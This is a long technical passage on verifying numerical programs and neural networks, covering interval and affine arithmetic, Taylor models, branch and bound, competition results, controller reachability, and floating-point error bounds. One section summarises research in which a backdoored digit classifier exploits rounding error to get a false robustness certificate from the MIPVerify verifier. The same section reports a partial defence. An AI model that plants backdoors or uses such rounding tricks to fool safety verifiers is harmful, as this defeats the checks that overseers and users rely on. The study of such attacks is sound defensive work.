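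The table shows the upper bound that each method gives for x(1 − x). The affine row uses the ordinary multiplication rule.

| Method | 1 piece | 2 pieces | 4 pieces | 100 pieces | Error with n pieces (n even) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.255 | 1/(2n) |
| Mean-value form | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.2969 | 0.250075 | 3/(4n²) |
| Affine arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.2813 | 0.25005 | 1/(2n²) |
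| Taylor model, degree 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Halving the width of each piece halves the error of plain intervals but quarters the error of the mean-value form and affine arithmetic. A Taylor model of degree k normally does better, because its remainder shrinks as the width raised to the power k + 1. For example, a degree-2 model of sin x on a piece that extends r to each side of its midpoint has a remainder of at most r³/6, so halving the piece makes this bound eight times smaller.

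These rates matter most when there are several inputs. Getting within 0.001 of the true maximum of x(1 − x) takes 500 pieces with plain intervals and 24 with affine arithmetic. If a function of five inputs needed the same number of pieces for each input, it would take 500⁵ boxes (about 31 trillion) with plain intervals and 24⁵ (about 8 million) with affine arithmetic.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the range into equal pieces wastes computation, because most of the range is usually easy to bound. Branch and bound splits a piece only if its bound has not yet shown whether the property holds. Suppose the property is that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.3 on [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.25 on [0, 0.25], so that piece needs no further splitting. The bound on [0.25, 0.5] is 0.375, which is above 0.3, so the verifier halves that piece and tries again. This process proves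 the property with 8 pieces of unequal width. Halving every piece equally would take 16, and the saving can be much larger with more inputs.

The verifier also evaluates the function at individual points during the search. Evaluating at x = 0.5, for example, would immediately refute the claim that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.24. With plain intervals, the search never ends for the true claim that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, because the computed upper bound is slightly above 0.25 on every piece that touches 0.5, however narrow the piece is. A property that holds with some margin is much easier to prove than one that only just holds.

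### Neural networks

Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum z. The most common choice is ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The interval rules above bound the weighted sum, and ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Applying these rules layer by layer is called interval propagation. It is fast, but the dependency problem arises at every layer because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs.

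Two neurons are enough to see this. Let x lie in [0, 1], and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = 0.5a − b

This network crudely approximates x(1 − x). Its output rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.25 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. Interval propagation puts a in [0, 1] and b in [0, 0.5], and therefore y in [−0.5, 0.5].

Linear bound propagation replaces the interval for each neuron with two straight lines, one below its output and one above. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. The uncertain case is l < 0 < u, for which

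αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which bends upwards and so stays below it. This replacement is called a linear relaxation.

In the example, x is never negative, so a = x. For b the sum is x − 0.5, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the relaxation gives α(x − 0.5) ≤ b ≤ x/2. The upper line for b gives a lower bound for the output, y ≥ x/2 − x/2 = 0. The lower line gives the upper bound y ≤ x/2 − α(x − 0.5). With α = 0 this bound can be as large as 0.5, but with α = 0.5 the x cancels and the bound is 0.25. The enclosure with α = 0.5 is therefore [0, 0.25], which is the true range.

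Zonotopes apply affine arithmetic to networks. A zonotope is the set of joint values that several affine forms with shared noise symbols can take. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. ReLU does not fit this shape, so the usual approach encloses it between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). In the example, this gives b = x/2 − 0.125 + 0.125η, where η is a new noise symbol. The range of b alone is [−0.25, 0.5], which is wider than the interval [0, 0.5] and includes negative values that ReLU cannot return. But x cancels again in y, leaving 0.125 − 0.125η, so y lies in [0, 0.25].

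In deeper networks these relaxations lose a little precision at each uncertain neuron, and the errors carry into later layers. Branch and bound recovers the lost precision by splitting a neuron into two cases. Here the verifier would treat b as off (x at most 0.5, so y = x/2) and then as on (x at least 0.5, so y = 0.5 − x/2). Both cases are exact for any α. However, k uncertain neurons can need up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Szász and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers depend on tight bounds to settle most branches early, and for very large networks the bounds may be too wide to settle any.

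### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Each test instance consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. For image networks, the property is usually that every image within a small distance of a given one gets the same label. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for "unknown" and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

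*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won by combining linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The α refers to the slopes in the relaxation, which the tool optimises automatically. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, using a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

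| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Time per question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | under 30 s on average | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence screening | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image labels, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
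| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | up to 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image labels (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image labels (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The questions were very different, though. Some of those about the large network let only a single pixel change, whereas the transformer questions let every pixel change slightly. The people who proposed the transformer questions had also removed any that a simple relaxation could easily answer, so the undecided share is not a failure rate for ordinary questions.

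When researchers first tried to verify the aircraft networks, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each answered all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question.

Branch and bound accounts for much of this success, as the results of a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple show. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without the splitting used in branch and bound. It proved 54 properties on the aircraft networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 139, and 161 against 418 on sentence screening. On a malware benchmark it proved 120 against 121, so for some networks the simple method does nearly as well.

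*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool came first, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so the higher total in 2026 does not by itself show that verifiers got better.

Some competition scores are suspect. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the false properties, so a broken verifier that always answered "true" would also get nearly full marks. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 results may still be right, but the competition cannot confirm them because it does not yet require tools to supply proofs that an independent checker could read. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs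 as a longer-term goal.

That goal has become more pressing because AI now writes verifiers too. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which finished a close second with 3,108 answers, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and one for the winner. That is an impressive test record, but tests don't prove that the code is correct, so anyone relying on one of Vibecheck's proofs has to include its AI-written code in the trusted base.

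Engineers who can retrain a network may find it easier to change the network than the verifier. Ladner and colleagues include six image networks trained to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of the images keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. A wider version is more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved this for only 60% of the images and left another 14% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The true share for the wider network could therefore be anywhere from 60% to almost 75%.

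Only a few benchmarks concern control. One combines a controller, the equations of the system it controls and a proposed invariant in a single network. The verifier must determine whether one time step preserves the invariant throughout a bounded region. Three tools settled all 12 cases, which had two to six state variables, and found that the invariant was preserved in six of them. Verification is considerably harder without an invariant, because the verifier has to compute enclosures over many time steps.

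### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the formula. Plain intervals take the least computation and give the true range when each variable occurs once. When variables recur but the formula is mostly sums, affine arithmetic or zonotopes can cancel repeated terms that plain intervals cannot. For smooth curved functions, the mean-value form works well on narrow ranges, and Taylor models are better if the ranges are wider or the bound has to be very tight. Methods can also be combined by intersecting their enclosures, because the true range lies within each one. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], plain intervals give [0, 1] and the mean-value form gives [−0.25, 0.75], so the range must lie within [0, 0.75].

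The number of inputs to a neural network usually determines where a verifier splits. It can split the input ranges when there are five inputs, but has to split on neurons when there are thousands. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, switches between the two in roughly this way. A large network may still be manageable if it has few inputs. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 verification problems for image generators with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters.

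Trying more than one verifier can also help. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* compares tools by the questions each one adds to those the others can solve, and finds that the best tools complement each other. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN had competitive scores on fully connected networks, yet each solved many questions that the other could not. The difference between tools was more extreme on the 2026 drone benchmark, where only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about the network, even though it has only 275 parameters.

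A poor choice usually shows early. Halving the input range should reduce the excess width to about a half with plain intervals and about a quarter with affine arithmetic. If the excess width hardly changes, a coarse step inside the formula may be adding a fixed error that splitting the input cannot remove. If unfinished pieces keep accumulating around one point, the property probably holds there with little or no margin, as x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25 does at 0.5, and a stronger design will help more than a longer search.

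Comparing an enclosure with thousands of sampled outputs takes little computation. If the enclosure is far wider than the spread of the samples, the method is probably too loose, although the samples may have missed rare extreme values. If even one exactly computed sample falls outside the enclosure, the verifier or its model of the function is wrong, and every proof that relied on it is in doubt. ACT has a built-in check that compares its bounds with sample runs of the network.

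## Carry the bound through time

A controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, each starting from the state in which the previous one left the machine. If the verifier has an invariant, a set of states that the machine cannot leave once inside, a proof about one control period covers all of them. Otherwise, the verifier has to compute an enclosure of the reachable set for each period in turn, and small excesses in width can grow quickly.

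### One control period at a time

Most digital controllers read their sensors at a fixed interval, the control period, and hold their output constant until the next reading. For each period, the verifier does the following:

1. Start with an enclosure of the machine's state.
2. Enclose the controller's output for every state in that enclosure.
3. Enclose the solutions of the plant's differential equations for all those states and outputs, at every instant of the period.
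4. If the result overlaps the unsafe region, stop and return "unknown".
5. Otherwise, take the enclosure at the end of the period as the start of the next.

To allow for rounding, the verifier can widen the controller's output in step 2 by the error budget. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) did this for 12 systems with the Nexus framework. Nexus proved seven of them safe for a limited time with an error limit of 10⁻³, and eight with a limit of 10⁻⁵.

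The repaired robot rule from earlier, v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), shows how the procedure can go wrong. Suppose the robot decides once a second, starts between 20 and 21 m from the wall, and makes no errors. Step 3 is easy because the robot moves at constant velocity between decisions. The table compares the true range of its distance from the wall with the range that plain intervals give.

| Seconds | True range (m) | Interval enclosure (m) |
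|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 21 | 20 to 21 |
| 1 | 13.83 to 14.73 | 13.72 to 14.84 |
| 2 | 8.53 to 9.27 | 8.25 to 9.55 |
| 3 | 4.43 to 4.96 | 3.86 to 5.53 |
| 4 | 1.86 to 2.14 | 0.80 to 3.24 |
| 5 | 0.79 to 0.88 | −1.14 to 2.99 |

The true range shrinks to 9 cm, because a robot that is further away drives faster and catches up, but the enclosure grows to over 4 m and includes collisions. A better bound on the controller would not help, since every velocity interval was already exact for its distance interval. The excess comes from the dependency problem. Subtracting the velocity interval from the distance interval allows a robot at 20 m to move at the speed the rule gives only at 21 m.

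The remedy is to bound the output by linear functions of p. For p between 20 and 21, the velocity lies between 6.166 + 0.1075(p − 20) and 6.168 + 0.1075(p − 20). Subtracting these bounds from p partly cancels the p terms, so the next distance lies between 13.832 and 14.727 m, which is within 2 mm of the true range at each end.

### Proving that a solution exists

Step 3 is harder for most plants because no formula gives their exact motion. An ordinary simulator approximates the solution without proving how far off it is. A validated integrator computes an enclosure of the solution. It must also prove that the solution exists for the whole period, because some solutions don't. For example, if x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², it reaches infinity after one second, and the solution can't be continued past that time.

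For a step of 0.1 seconds, the integrator starts with a trial box, say [1, 1.2]. While x is in this box, its rate of growth lies between 1 and 1.44, so it can grow by at most 0.144 during the step. This puts x in [1, 1.144]. Because that range is inside the trial box, a solution is proved to exist for the whole step and to stay in [1, 1.144].

Émile Picard's method makes this argument rigorous and removes the apparent circularity of assuming that x is in the box to show that x stays there. The method starts with any continuous curve that begins at 1 and stays in the box, computes the growth rate x² along it, and adds up that growth to get a new curve. The test guarantees that the new curve also stays in the box. Because x² is smooth, repeating these steps produces curves that converge to the solution, which is the curve that the steps leave unchanged.

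The box covers every instant of the step, so the verifier can use it to check for collisions between samples. A Taylor expansion then gives a narrower enclosure for the end of the step:

x(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 + 0.005 × x″

Here x″ is the second derivative at some unknown moment in the step. It equals 2x³, which lies between 2 and 2.995 in the box, so x(0.1) lies in [1.110, 1.115], which contains the exact value, 1.111.

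If the test fails, the integrator tries a larger box or a shorter step. In this example, no box passes for a first step longer than 0.25 seconds, although the solution exists for a full second. The same test works for a range of starting values if an interval replaces the 1.

### The wrapping effect

Even a perfect integrator loses precision if it has to enclose its result in a box after every step. For a weight on a frictionless spring, in suitable units, the point given by its position and velocity moves in a circle about the origin, and a square of possible states rotates with it without changing size.

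Suppose the square has sides of length 1 and turns by 45 degrees in each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of length √2, or about 1.41. The verifier then treats every point in that box as possible, turns the whole box by another 45 degrees, and encloses the result in a new box with sides of length 2. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn, but the box has sides 16 times too long and 256 times the area. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

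Shorter steps make the enclosing box grow more over a full turn. Each step of angle θ multiplies the box's side by cos θ + sin θ, so 360 steps of one degree make the side about 480 times too long. As the steps get shorter, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

Zonotopes avoid this growth because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope. We can write the original square as x = 0.5ε₁ and y = 0.5ε₂. Two rotations of 45 degrees give x = −0.5ε₂ and y = 0.5ε₁, which is exactly the right square. But the list of symbols grows over time. A drone controller with 192 neurons can add a symbol for each neuron in every control period, or 9,600 symbols over 50 periods. Verifiers keep the list short by replacing many small terms with a box, which brings back some wrapping.

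A Taylor model can instead describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder interval. Wrapping affects only the remainder interval, and the polynomial can represent a curved set, which a zonotope cannot. However, the drone model has 12 state variables and needs a polynomial in 12 variables for each of them. Each polynomial has 455 coefficients at degree 3 and 6,188 at degree 5.

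The integrator can also change coordinates so that the axes of the box turn with the set. This takes little memory and works well when the motion is nearly linear over a step. But the box swells when the plant squeezes the axes together. If two axes are only one degree apart, writing an error of size 1 at right angles to one of them takes coefficients of about 57. To prevent this, the integrator can choose new perpendicular axes at each step, though this causes some wrapping.

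Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, connect all the control periods in one large graph, in which copies of the neural network alternate with the plant equations. They propagate linear bounds through the whole graph, so terms from the same starting state can cancel even across different periods. When the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable partway through the run. They report significant improvements over earlier tools. Their model moves in discrete steps, so a proof about a continuous machine also has to bound what happens between steps.

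### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verifiers for physical systems, and one category covers neural-network controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, an extension of zonotopes that can represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the plant with the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes for the network. immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table gives the computing time for each proof on some benchmarks, with a dash where the report lists no result.

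| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s | – |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 14 min | – |
| Drone with four rotors | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | not proved | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | not proved | – |
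| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | – | not proved | – |

Most of the proofs start from a small set of states, and the size of that set can decide whether a proof succeeds. JuliaReach could verify the drone only after its starting ranges were shrunk by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions, to a trillionth of the original volume. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after each of four ranges was cut to 40% of its original width, leaving about 2.6% of the volume. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the verifier has to carry the bounds through 500 control periods. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the rapid control steps make the bounds too loose.

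The docking benchmark remained unsolved for another year. Its equations are simple, but the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the safety condition nonlinear. CORA's reachable set grew explosively even though the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes on the drone, largely because it needed 1,024 separate starting boxes. Retraining the controller can save far more time than using a faster computer. CORA's proof for the obstacle-avoiding robot was about 180 times faster when the robot's network had been trained on sets of states instead of single points.

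Some of the controllers were unsafe. For example, three tools found that a simple airplane model leaves its permitted range, and in JuliaReach's counterexample it does so within 0.7 seconds. The result can also depend on how often the controller updates. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification if it updates every 0.05 seconds, but the same network fails with immrax, which assumes continuous updates. The immrax results in the table also assume this.

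Progress since 2025 has been slow. The benchmarks were the same in both years, and the returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same ones. JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, whereas the verifiers in the previous section handled some networks with millions of parameters when they analysed the network alone.

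### Safety for ever

More computing time may extend a proof from five seconds to fifty, but it will not reach "always" unless the enclosure eventually falls inside a set that the verifier has already covered. A barrier function can prove safety for unlimited time without following the machine at all. It assigns a number B to every state so that:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state;
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state;
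- B never increases while the closed loop runs.

B therefore never rises above 0, and the machine never becomes unsafe. For the weight on the spring, B = x² + y² − 0.5 works if every state with B above 0 counts as unsafe. The starting states form a square inside the circle B = 0, and the motion turns each state about the origin, which leaves B unchanged. One line of algebra gives a bound that holds for all time, whereas the boxes were 16 times too wide after one turn.

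A Lyapunov function V also proves that the machine settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along every motion until the machine reaches the target. If the set of states with V ≤ c is bounded, a machine that starts in the set never leaves it, so V also proves safety when the set contains no unsafe states.

Finding such a function is often difficult, so researchers train neural networks to propose one. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and a candidate can pass many samples and still be wrong. Suppose the spring now has friction, so that position x changes at the rate v and velocity v changes at the rate −x − v. Training proposes V = x² + 1.61xv + v², which is positive everywhere except at the target. Its rate of change is

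−1.61x² − 1.61xv − 0.39v²

This rate of change is negative in most directions from the target, but at x = −0.5 and v = 1 it is +0.0125. It is positive in about 4.5% of directions, so 50 random test states would all miss those directions about one time in ten. A verifier that uses branch and bound can find such a state, and the designer then adds it to the training data and tries again. Replacing 1.61 with 1 gives a function that works, because its rate of change is exactly −V.

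The same check is much harder when V and the controller are both networks. The verifier has to bound the slope of V multiplied by the plant's equations over every state in the region. V also stops decreasing at the target, which leaves no margin there, so verifiers usually exclude a small region around the target and analyse that region separately.

Surveying earlier work in 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that researchers had verified learned certificates in continuous time only for controllers with a single linear layer, while others had skipped the verification. The one-step invariant proofs at VNN-COMP 2026 suggest some progress since then, though only for small systems.

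Engineers can also use a barrier function while the machine runs, to override any command that would break the function's conditions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies such functions, called control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

### The aircraft networks that passed their tests and still collided

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a very large table, and researchers proposed compressing the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or to do nothing.

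These networks became a standard test for verifiers, but most of the properties tested concern a single decision. A typical property requires the network to advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this does not establish that the turn avoids a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move and what the networks advise afterwards.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the complete system avoids collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This left finitely many possible inputs, so they could run the network on each relevant one instead of analysing its neurons. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets and traced each one backwards, a second at a time, to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft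 safely far apart. For a fixed turn command, the motion is linear in the coordinates they chose, so their polytopes could represent each earlier set exactly, with no wrapping effect.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions with the original networks, without the rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the system suddenly switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

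The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make the collisions stronger evidence against the system, because it failed under conditions that favoured it.

Random simulation was much less effective. On average, 17 of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude ended in a collision. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, no aircraft flying faster than 343 ft/s collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

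Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The theorem applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs. It also defines a collision as two aircraft being within 500 ft of each other at one of the one-second checks. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, get 2,400 ft closer in a second, so they could enter and leave that range between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets could extend the method to continuous time.

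The climb and descend networks from the section on error budgets belong to a related system, VerticalCAS. The earlier proof for two of them, by Teuber and colleagues, holds for unlimited time, but only if the intruder flies level, and it excludes the advice "clear of conflict". The other six networks they analysed are unsafe, and they mapped every region of dangerous advice, finding 5,259 to 49,428 per network. In one example, a network's advice changes from climb to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When they also let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found failures even in the two networks proved safe for level flight.

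VerticalCAS is also an ARCH-COMP benchmark, with four starting vertical speeds and ten one-second steps. If the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration that the advice allows, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety for one of the four speeds and find violations for the other three.

Researchers still use the original 45 networks to test verifiers on single decisions, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

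## Bound the rounding error when the arithmetic is known

Most of the network proofs in the last two sections are about networks that calculate with exact real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, nnenum and CORA among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. In practice, both the network and the verifier round, and rounding in the verifier can produce a false proof even about a network with exact arithmetic.

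Programmers can deal with the verifier's rounding by writing a more careful verifier. To account for the controller's rounding, the safety proof must include a deviation bound, which is a proved limit on how much the computed output can differ from the exact one. Calculating that limit requires knowing the controller's number format and rounding mode.

### False proofs from rounding in the verifier

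*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on MIPVerify, which turns a question about a network into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Its answers are exact in principle, but the solvers use 64-bit floating point, which introduces rounding error. The researchers added a backdoor to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that a slight change to any image would trigger a wrong answer. MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause a wrong answer for 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%. In a separate test on a tiny network, all three solvers tested gave the wrong verdict.

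They also found a partial defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verifying. This did not affect the network's accuracy. It disabled the backdoor about half the time, and when the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes false proofs for networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify on 64 images with altered brightness and five ways of running the networks, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, MIPVerify reported that no image within a certain distance would get a different label, but they found one that did. Rounding could contribute both in the networks, which ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and in the solver, which used 64-bit. One fast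 but less accurate algorithm for graphics processors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection against false proofs caused by rounding error. CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, could not prove any of the borderline claims about handwritten digits that Jia and Rinard gave it, but it did produce a false proof for a network they had built to cause one.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary, to allow for rounding, guarantees nothing, because nobody has proved how large the verifier's error can be. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples even for unaltered test images, at distances that a certifier had declared safe.

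Verifiers can avoid this problem by rounding every interval outwards, as PyRAT does, or by calculating with exact fractions. In 2025, James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray published a certifier that uses fractions, which they also formally verified. Its calculations contain no harmful rounding, but its certificates still apply to a network that doesn't round.

### The error of one operation

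The standard model of floating-point error combines the relative error δ from the first section with the tiny absolute error, η, that subnormal results need. For any basic operation ∘ (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) whose result does not overflow, the computed result is

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η

As before, δ lies between −u and u. For addition and subtraction, η is zero, because the format can exactly represent any sum or difference of two of its numbers if the result is small enough to be subnormal.

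Murray found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces subnormals with zero in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and has no supported way to turn this off. The model can still cover such software. For 32-bit arithmetic, this requires raising the limit on η from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶ and applying it to additions as well. The larger limit is only about 10⁻³⁸, so it makes almost no difference to the final bound.

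The robot's rule, v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), contains an addition, a division and a subtraction. Call their relative errors δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, and write q for 100/(p + 10). If we ignore products of two errors, which contribute only about 10⁻¹⁴ here, then

computed v − exact v = q(δ₁ − δ₂) + vδ₃

This is at most u(2q + |v|). For distances from 0 to 100 m, the worst case is at the wall, where q = 10 and v = −0.5, so the error is at most 20.5u, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m/s. The proof about the robot allowed a velocity error of 0.25 m/s, roughly 200,000 times the bound on the 32-bit rounding error.

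### The error of a long sum

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to dot products, which are sums of the form w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ with weights w and inputs z. Suppose n = 3 and the machine adds from left to right. Rounding multiplies the first product by a factor (1 + δ) when the machine computes it, by a second such factor when the machine adds w₂z₂, and by a third when it adds w₃z₃.

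In a sum of n products, each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, in whatever order the machine adds them. It therefore picks up at most n factors, each between 1 − u and 1 + u. Multiplied together, these factors differ from 1 by at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

The error in the dot product is therefore at most γₙ(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), plus a tiny allowance for subnormal numbers. The table gives γₙ for two common input sizes, the 784 pixels of a black-and-white handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset and the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

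| Format | u | γₙ for n = 784 | γₙ for n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

When nu is small, γₙ is close to nu, so doubling the length of the sum doubles the bound. In 16-bit arithmetic, nu is not small. Even if all 784 products are positive, the bound allows the sum to be wrong by 47%. The actual error is usually much smaller because many of the rounding errors cancel, but a worst-case bound must also cover sums where they don't.

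The bound is proportional to the sum of the magnitudes, which can be far larger than the answer. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the example from the first section, the magnitudes add up to about 2²⁵ and γ₃ is about 3 × 2⁻²⁴, so the error is at most about 6. The actual error in 32-bit arithmetic was 1. The bound is correct, but it only places the computed answer between about −5 and 7.

### From one layer to the next

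Murray uses γₙ to bound the deviation of a whole network. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and in most layers applies ReLU. Computing ReLU adds no rounding error, because it returns either its input or 0. Murray's theory does not yet cover smooth functions such as tanh, which do add rounding error when computed.

The error model fails if anything overflows, so his certifier rules out overflow first. For each layer, it uses a limit r on the length of the exact input vector and a limit D on the computed vector's distance from it. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The computed input vector is therefore no longer than r + D, and the magnitudes of the products in any of the layer's dot products add up to at most S, which is (r + D) times the length of the longest row of weights. The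 layer passes if S(1 + γₙ), plus the largest bias and a tiny allowance, is below the largest finite floating-point number, and if no single product can exceed that number.

This check uses D, which comes from an error model that holds only if nothing overflows. The certifier avoids circular reasoning by checking the layers in order. The network's input is exact, so D₀ = 0 and the certifier can check the first layer. Once that layer passes, the error model applies to it and gives D₁, which the certifier uses to check the second layer.

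The deviation then follows the recurrence

D_l = α_l D_(l−1) + β_l

where α_l is the most that layer l can magnify the deviation it receives, and β_l is the most that its own rounding can add. Let s be the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector (its spectral norm), and let t be the same factor after removing all the minus signs from the matrix. Then, apart from the allowance for subnormal numbers,

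α_l = s + κt
β_l = κtr + u × (length of the bias vector)

with κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ), which covers both the dot products and the addition of the biases. The formulas use t because the rounding error depends on the magnitudes of the products, even when the products cancel.

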